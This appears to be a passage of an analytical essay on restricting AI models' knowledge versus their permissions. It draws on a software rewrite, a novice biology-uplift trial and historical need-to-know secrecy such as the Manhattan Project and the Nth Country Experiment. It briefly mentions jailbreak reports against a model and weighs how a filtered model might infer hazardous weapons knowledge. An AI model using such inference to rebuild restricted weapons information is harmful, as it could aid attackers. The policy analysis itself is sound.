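A large programming project from 2026 shows what users get from generality. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code, installs software libraries and runs tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, using a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the work. Willison (2026) calls the project extremely sophisticated and highlights its trial runs and adversarial reviews. The new version has been part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since 17 June.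 Programmers hope a rewrite will go unnoticed, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed the change.

The job required knowledge of both languages and of everything Bun does. Sumner wanted to get rid of crashes that came partly from mixing two ways of managing memory. Many exploits also depend on errors in memory management, so a model that had never learned about such errors would have been safer but much worse at this job.

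The agents also needed broad permissions, since porting a program requires changing files throughout it and repeatedly running the compiler and tests. But they had no obvious need for a bank account or the company's email, and a developer could confine work like this to one isolated copy of the project. Bun is therefore better evidence against restricting a model's knowledge than against restricting its permissions. It is also only one case, and Sumner has an interest in it because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

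### Estimating the harm that restrictions prevent

Refusals are much easier to count than attacks that never happened. Cybersecurity tests can come fairly close to the real harm, because both consist of running programs on a computer. Even so, restricting one model prevents little if attackers can use another. The researchers who complained about Fable 5 said that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could reproduce what the jailbreak reports had found. Their claim covered only those reports, not everything the unrestricted model can do.

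In biology, an attacker also has to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help novices with this work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. 77 randomly chosen participants could use the leading models of summer 2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

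The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless kind used in gene therapy. They had to choose their own materials and find their own instructions. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

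The models seem to have helped with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

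The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

This trial is the best direct evidence on the threat that most of these arguments start from, a novice with a chatbot. It suggests that restricting the models of mid-2025 would have prevented less harm than their scores on biology tests implied. Restriction could still have had some benefit, because so few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but fewer did. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

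The trial is weaker evidence about newer models. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. That judgement rests on work by expert testers, automated tests and a tabletop exercise with PhD biologists. The trial is a reason to be cautious about such evidence, since the 2025 models also did well on paper. But models have improved a lot since then, and people have become better at using them. Anthropic is also worried about state weapons programmes, whose staff can already culture cells and would notice many of the mistakes that made the students fail.

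Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The obvious next step would be to repeat the trial with 2026 models, but it would need many more participants. If 6.6% of beginners without a model still finished the core tasks, the researchers would need roughly 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

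## Historical cases: need-to-know rules in secret programmes

Governments have restricted what people know for much longer than the few years developers have spent restricting what AI systems know. Historians can now judge how well some of the governments' rules worked. The usual rule is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their task requires. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, applied it to more than 100,000 people.

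### Groves's rule

The first restrictions came from the physicists themselves. According to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, their plan to censor their own research on nuclear fission soon gave way to the project's formal secrecy. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge in September 1942. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that everyone had to understand their own part in the effort thoroughly, but "that, and nothing more" (quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part*, 2025).

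According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source of knowledge* (2025) shows that Groves also worried that an enemy could work out the secret from harmless scraps. He therefore tried to keep out of print anything that might draw attention to the project, especially in publications that might reach someone who knew enough science to guess the rest. A developer who filters training data similarly worries that a model could infer a missing fact from scattered documents.

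Groves thought the rule also made the work more efficient, because it made people "stick to their knitting", as he put it in the memoir. Harris (2021) writes in *How nuclear information has been hidden* that many physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, saw the secrecy as contrary to scientific ideals. Goldberg (1995) explains in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many components the project needed.

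J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought the scientists could not solve hard problems without exchanging ideas. The laboratory stood on an isolated mesa, with guards at the gates and censors reading the mail, so people could talk more freely inside without much information getting out. The project's need-to-know rules were therefore looser for people who had to invent something than for those doing routine work.

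The rule also kept information from people who might have supervised Groves. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves says that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman had heard nothing about the project until he became President in April 1945. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, from the same publisher, he recalls not telling a superior that work on one essential component was going badly, and adds that nobody in that position should have given him such freedom.

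### The operators at Oak Ridge

At a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women watched panels of dials and turned knobs to keep the needles within set limits. Their machines separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the more common kind, but nobody told the operators this. Many had come straight from high school, and many learned what the plant was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

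Their ignorance did not make them worse at the job. Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the project's day-to-day business, describes in *The Road to Trinity* a production race that these operators won against the scientists who had developed the machines. Nichols thought they won because they followed their instructions, while the scientists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

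This result supports restricting knowledge, but it depended on the operators' instructions. The operators did not need to know the physics because people who did had worked out in advance what each needle should read.

The staff who stored the uranium also knew too little, and in their case the ignorance was dangerous. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, tells the story in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving containers of uranium solution. They planned to handle the purified uranium in the same way, not knowing that too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction and release a deadly burst of radiation. The Army had estimated a safe amount, but didn't know that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water.

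Even the visiting inspectors missed part of the danger, because they noted a large number of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to tell the plant's managers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for their safety unless they understood the hazard. The Army let him explain, and the engineers changed their plans.

Feynman was a famous storyteller and gave this account thirty years later, so some details may be unreliable. If it is broadly right, the managers needed the information even by Groves's own rule. But the people who decided what the managers needed to know did not understand the hazard well enough to see this.

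### Szilard's complaint

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the chain reaction from the start, thought compartmentalization had seriously delayed the bomb. Szilard (1944) set out his case in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, to prepare for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who directed much of America's wartime research. From the autumn of 1940, the rules prevented two groups at Columbia University from discussing their work freely. One group, which included Szilard and Enrico Fermi, studied fission, and the other, which included Harold Urey, studied ways to separate uranium.

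Szilard's group had already made the relevant measurements. But because they had too little contact with Urey, they did not realise that separated uranium could make a bomb of small weight. A handful of British physicists who could discuss both subjects did realise it, and the British government told the Americans in mid-1941. By this account, the Americans already had the facts they needed, but they were split between two groups at the same university.

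Szilard also argued that nobody can tell beforehand who will invent a better method. He wanted the project to give the basic facts to large groups of scientists, including those who did not need them for their current jobs.

In December 1945, Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because scientists could not put "2 and 2" together. Leviero reports in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* that Szilard also claimed the Americans would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe if they had reached the British conclusion in the autumn of 1940.

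Szilard's own dates suggest that the eighteen-month figure is too high. The British message arrived less than a year after the autumn of 1940, so the missed conclusion accounts for perhaps nine months of direct delay. In his 1944 notes, he also blamed poor funding, trouble getting materials and four months lost with an unsuitable engineering firm. Some of the remaining delay could come from inventions that people never made because they lacked the facts, but he admitted that it was impossible to say what those inventions would have been.

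Szilard was not a neutral witness either. In an interview on the Nuclear Museum's website, Groves says that James Conant, another of the project's leaders, had warned him that Szilard wanted the scientists to run it and resented the administrators. Groves had his own reasons to repeat this. The comparison with the British is still useful evidence, because physicists who were free to talk reached a conclusion that equally well-informed but divided groups had missed.

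### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret communist, came to the United States with a British team in late 1943. He worked first in New York on one method of separating uranium, then moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He gave information from both places to the Soviet Union and confessed in 1950.

In New York, the need-to-know rule seems to have limited what Fuchs could reveal. According to his courier, Harry Gold, Fuchs thought the separation plant might be in Georgia or Alabama. At Los Alamos, his job included calculations central to the design of the bomb, so he could pass on some of the project's most valuable secrets without stealing anyone else's papers. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of an American one.

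A need-to-know rule can limit the secrets a person could betray to those their job requires. A machine operator may need to know almost nothing, but the weapon's designers may need to know nearly everything. Compartmentalization was therefore weakest for the designers, and the project had to rely on their loyalty. British officials had cleared Fuchs, and Groves accepted their judgement.

### The Nth Country Experiment

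The Nth Country Experiment tested what people could do without the access to secrets that Fuchs had. In the early 1960s, American officials worried about how many more countries would get nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design a bomb from unclassified sources.

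The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished physics doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They aimed to produce a credible design for a weapon with militarily significant explosive power, so that a few such weapons would affect a small country's foreign relations.

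Under the ground rules in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the physicists could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory's staff for calculations or experiments that used only openly published information and techniques. They also needed security clearances, because American law would make whatever they designed secret as soon as they thought of it.

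The greatest risk to the experiment was that somebody would give the participants a hint. Livermore isolated them from the rest of the laboratory and made them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Staff volunteered no information. W. J. Frank, who edited the reports, compared them to a New Englander who is asked whether a road goes to Boston and says yes, without mentioning that the traveller is going the wrong way.

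The work took about three person-years, almost half of it spent on writing and documentation. The physicists submitted their final report in December 1966 and received the results of a hypothetical test in April 1967. The laboratory judged that the design would have worked, producing an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

This is strong evidence that secrecy did not make the design impossible to find, but it comes from a single trial with unusually able people. None of the three had been trained in weapons work, but Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. They had access to Livermore's computers, and they reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in published literature. Unlike the wartime scientists, they could read two decades of newer research and knew from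 the start that a bomb was possible.

The exercise also left out the hardest parts for a real country, which are producing the nuclear material, manufacturing the parts and dealing with other governments. A typical estimate in Livermore's report put the facilities for producing the material at $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Treaties, alliances and a lack of interest explain some of this, but the National Security Archive still considers access to the material the largest barrier. In the terms used for AI, limiting affordances has probably done more to stop nuclear weapons spreading than limiting knowledge has.

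Enforcing secrecy can also reveal information. In 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland, a journalist who had tried to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. The government may have accidentally leaked the secret by trying to suppress his drawings, a possibility raised in Physics Today. An AI system that answers a hundred questions and refuses the next could similarly show a user which idea is important.

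### Secret patents

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case, but secrecy rules also covered many ordinary technologies. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports that the office had issued 11,182 such orders by June 1945, covering roughly one application in 25. They affected radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and fuel production. An inventor who disclosed a secret invention risked loss of the patent, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

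A recommendation from any one of four agencies was enough to impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it early. Gross quotes a contemporary who said the natural tendency was to "play it safe". Most orders therefore lasted until November 1945, when the government cancelled nearly all of them at once.

To measure the effect of secrecy orders on later patenting, Gross compared firms that had different shares of their applications made secret. For every additional ten percentage points of a firm's applications in a field that were made secret, its chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 fell by about 2.7 percentage points compared with before the war. For small firms, the fall was about 6.7 points. The effect was still present in the late 1950s. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this explains the fall among small firms less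 well.

Secrecy also seems to have delayed, rather than ended, later work that built on the inventions. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents in the same class that officials had reviewed but left public. Secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret only briefly, were about 6 points more likely to be cited. The gap came mainly from inventions made a few years afterwards and then faded.

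Gross also found evidence that the orders kept information out of print. He tracked 1,143 new technical word stems from wartime patent titles, nearly 100 of which first appeared in secret patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents did not spread noticeably faster than the others in patents or published books. Their use jumped once the orders ended. But this measures only what people published, so it would miss anything that spies such as Fuchs passed to foreign governments.

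### Information that nobody asked for

Intelligence agencies also have to decide who needs to know something, often before anyone understands why it matters. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks for the US government, criticised the agencies' need-to-know rules in its 2004 report because they assumed "it is possible to know, in advance, who will need to use the information".

In one of its examples, the National Security Agency had information in January 2000 that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. People have little reason to request information if they don't know it exists.

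The Commission also blamed incentives. Officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little, and nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of keeping too much secret. The Commission recommended writing each report first in a form that many people could read, leaving out how the agency got the information. Users could then ask for more, and the system would record who had seen what. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Congress made information sharing a legal requirement later in 2004.

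Wider sharing also had risks. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a military network and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department had made its cables available on that network partly because of the push for sharing after 2001, and it cut off the network's access to them after the leak.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

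In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege, a design principle for computer systems. The comparison fits some AI systems better than others.

Groves could not choose what his staff had learned before he hired them, and his physicists knew enough to guess much of what he withheld. An AI developer can choose everything a model is trained on, which is an advantage, especially for narrow systems. The advantage is smaller for a general model trained on everything except one hazardous subject. If that model also has a search tool, it is in much the same position as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, who had a good scientific education and a large library but no background in weapons design.

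An AI system could do the same work much faster. Three person-years is about 6,000 working hours. A hundred copies of a model as able as those physicists, working at the same pace, could finish in 60 hours if the work could be split evenly among them. A restriction that would delay a small group of people for years might therefore delay a capable AI system for only a few days.

Separating AI systems should be easier than separating people. Workers at Oak Ridge shared dormitories and buses, and nobody could make them forget what they had heard. A developer can run two copies of a model with no connection between them and erase each copy's context after a task. However, the copies share the same weights, so they have the same knowledge from training. Groves could assign the dials to one person and the chemistry to another, but a developer who wants to divide knowledge like this needs different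 models or one with removable modules.

The Manhattan Project also had protections besides limiting what its staff knew. It investigated them, most of them wanted their country to win the war, and anyone who leaked secrets could expect prison. These protections depended on motives that officials understood reasonably well, and Fuchs still got past them. An AI developer has less reason to trust its judgement of a model's motives and can't assume that the model fears punishment. A need-to-know rule for AI therefore has to provide more of the protection by itself, as a motivation-agnostic safety claim also requires.

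Groves mostly wanted to stop his workers from telling others what they knew. An operator who learned the purpose of her machine could not have built a bomb herself. With an AI system, the developer may worry that the restricted system itself will cause the harm. The historical record contains less evidence about that problem, and evidence that secrecy kept words out of print does not show that it would stop a capable system from acting.

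It is harder to predict what a model will infer than what a person will. Groves could ask a physicist what a reader might guess from published fragments, but a developer has no equally good way to predict what a filtered model might infer. However, the developer can test the model many times, which Groves could not do with his staff.

The harms of ignorance seem to apply most directly to AI. Oak Ridge's managers stored uranium unsafely because nobody had told them about the hazard. Similarly, a coding assistant that no longer understands security flaws may leave them in its code. The Commission's objection also applies to pretraining filtering, because filtering happens before any user has asked for anything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a database of dual-use research for trusted users, which would be close to what the Commission recommended if the database recorded each request. However,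 a model may not request the missing material if it doesn't know the material would help.

The Nth Country Experiment is also a useful model for testing AI. An evaluator could give a filtered model a hazardous goal, good tools and plenty of time, but no hints from anyone who knows the answer. Independent experts could then judge the result, as Livermore's weapons designers did. If the model succeeded, the evaluator would have to keep the dangerous information it produced secret. Livermore had the same problem, and the US government still withholds most of the physicists' report more than fifty years later.
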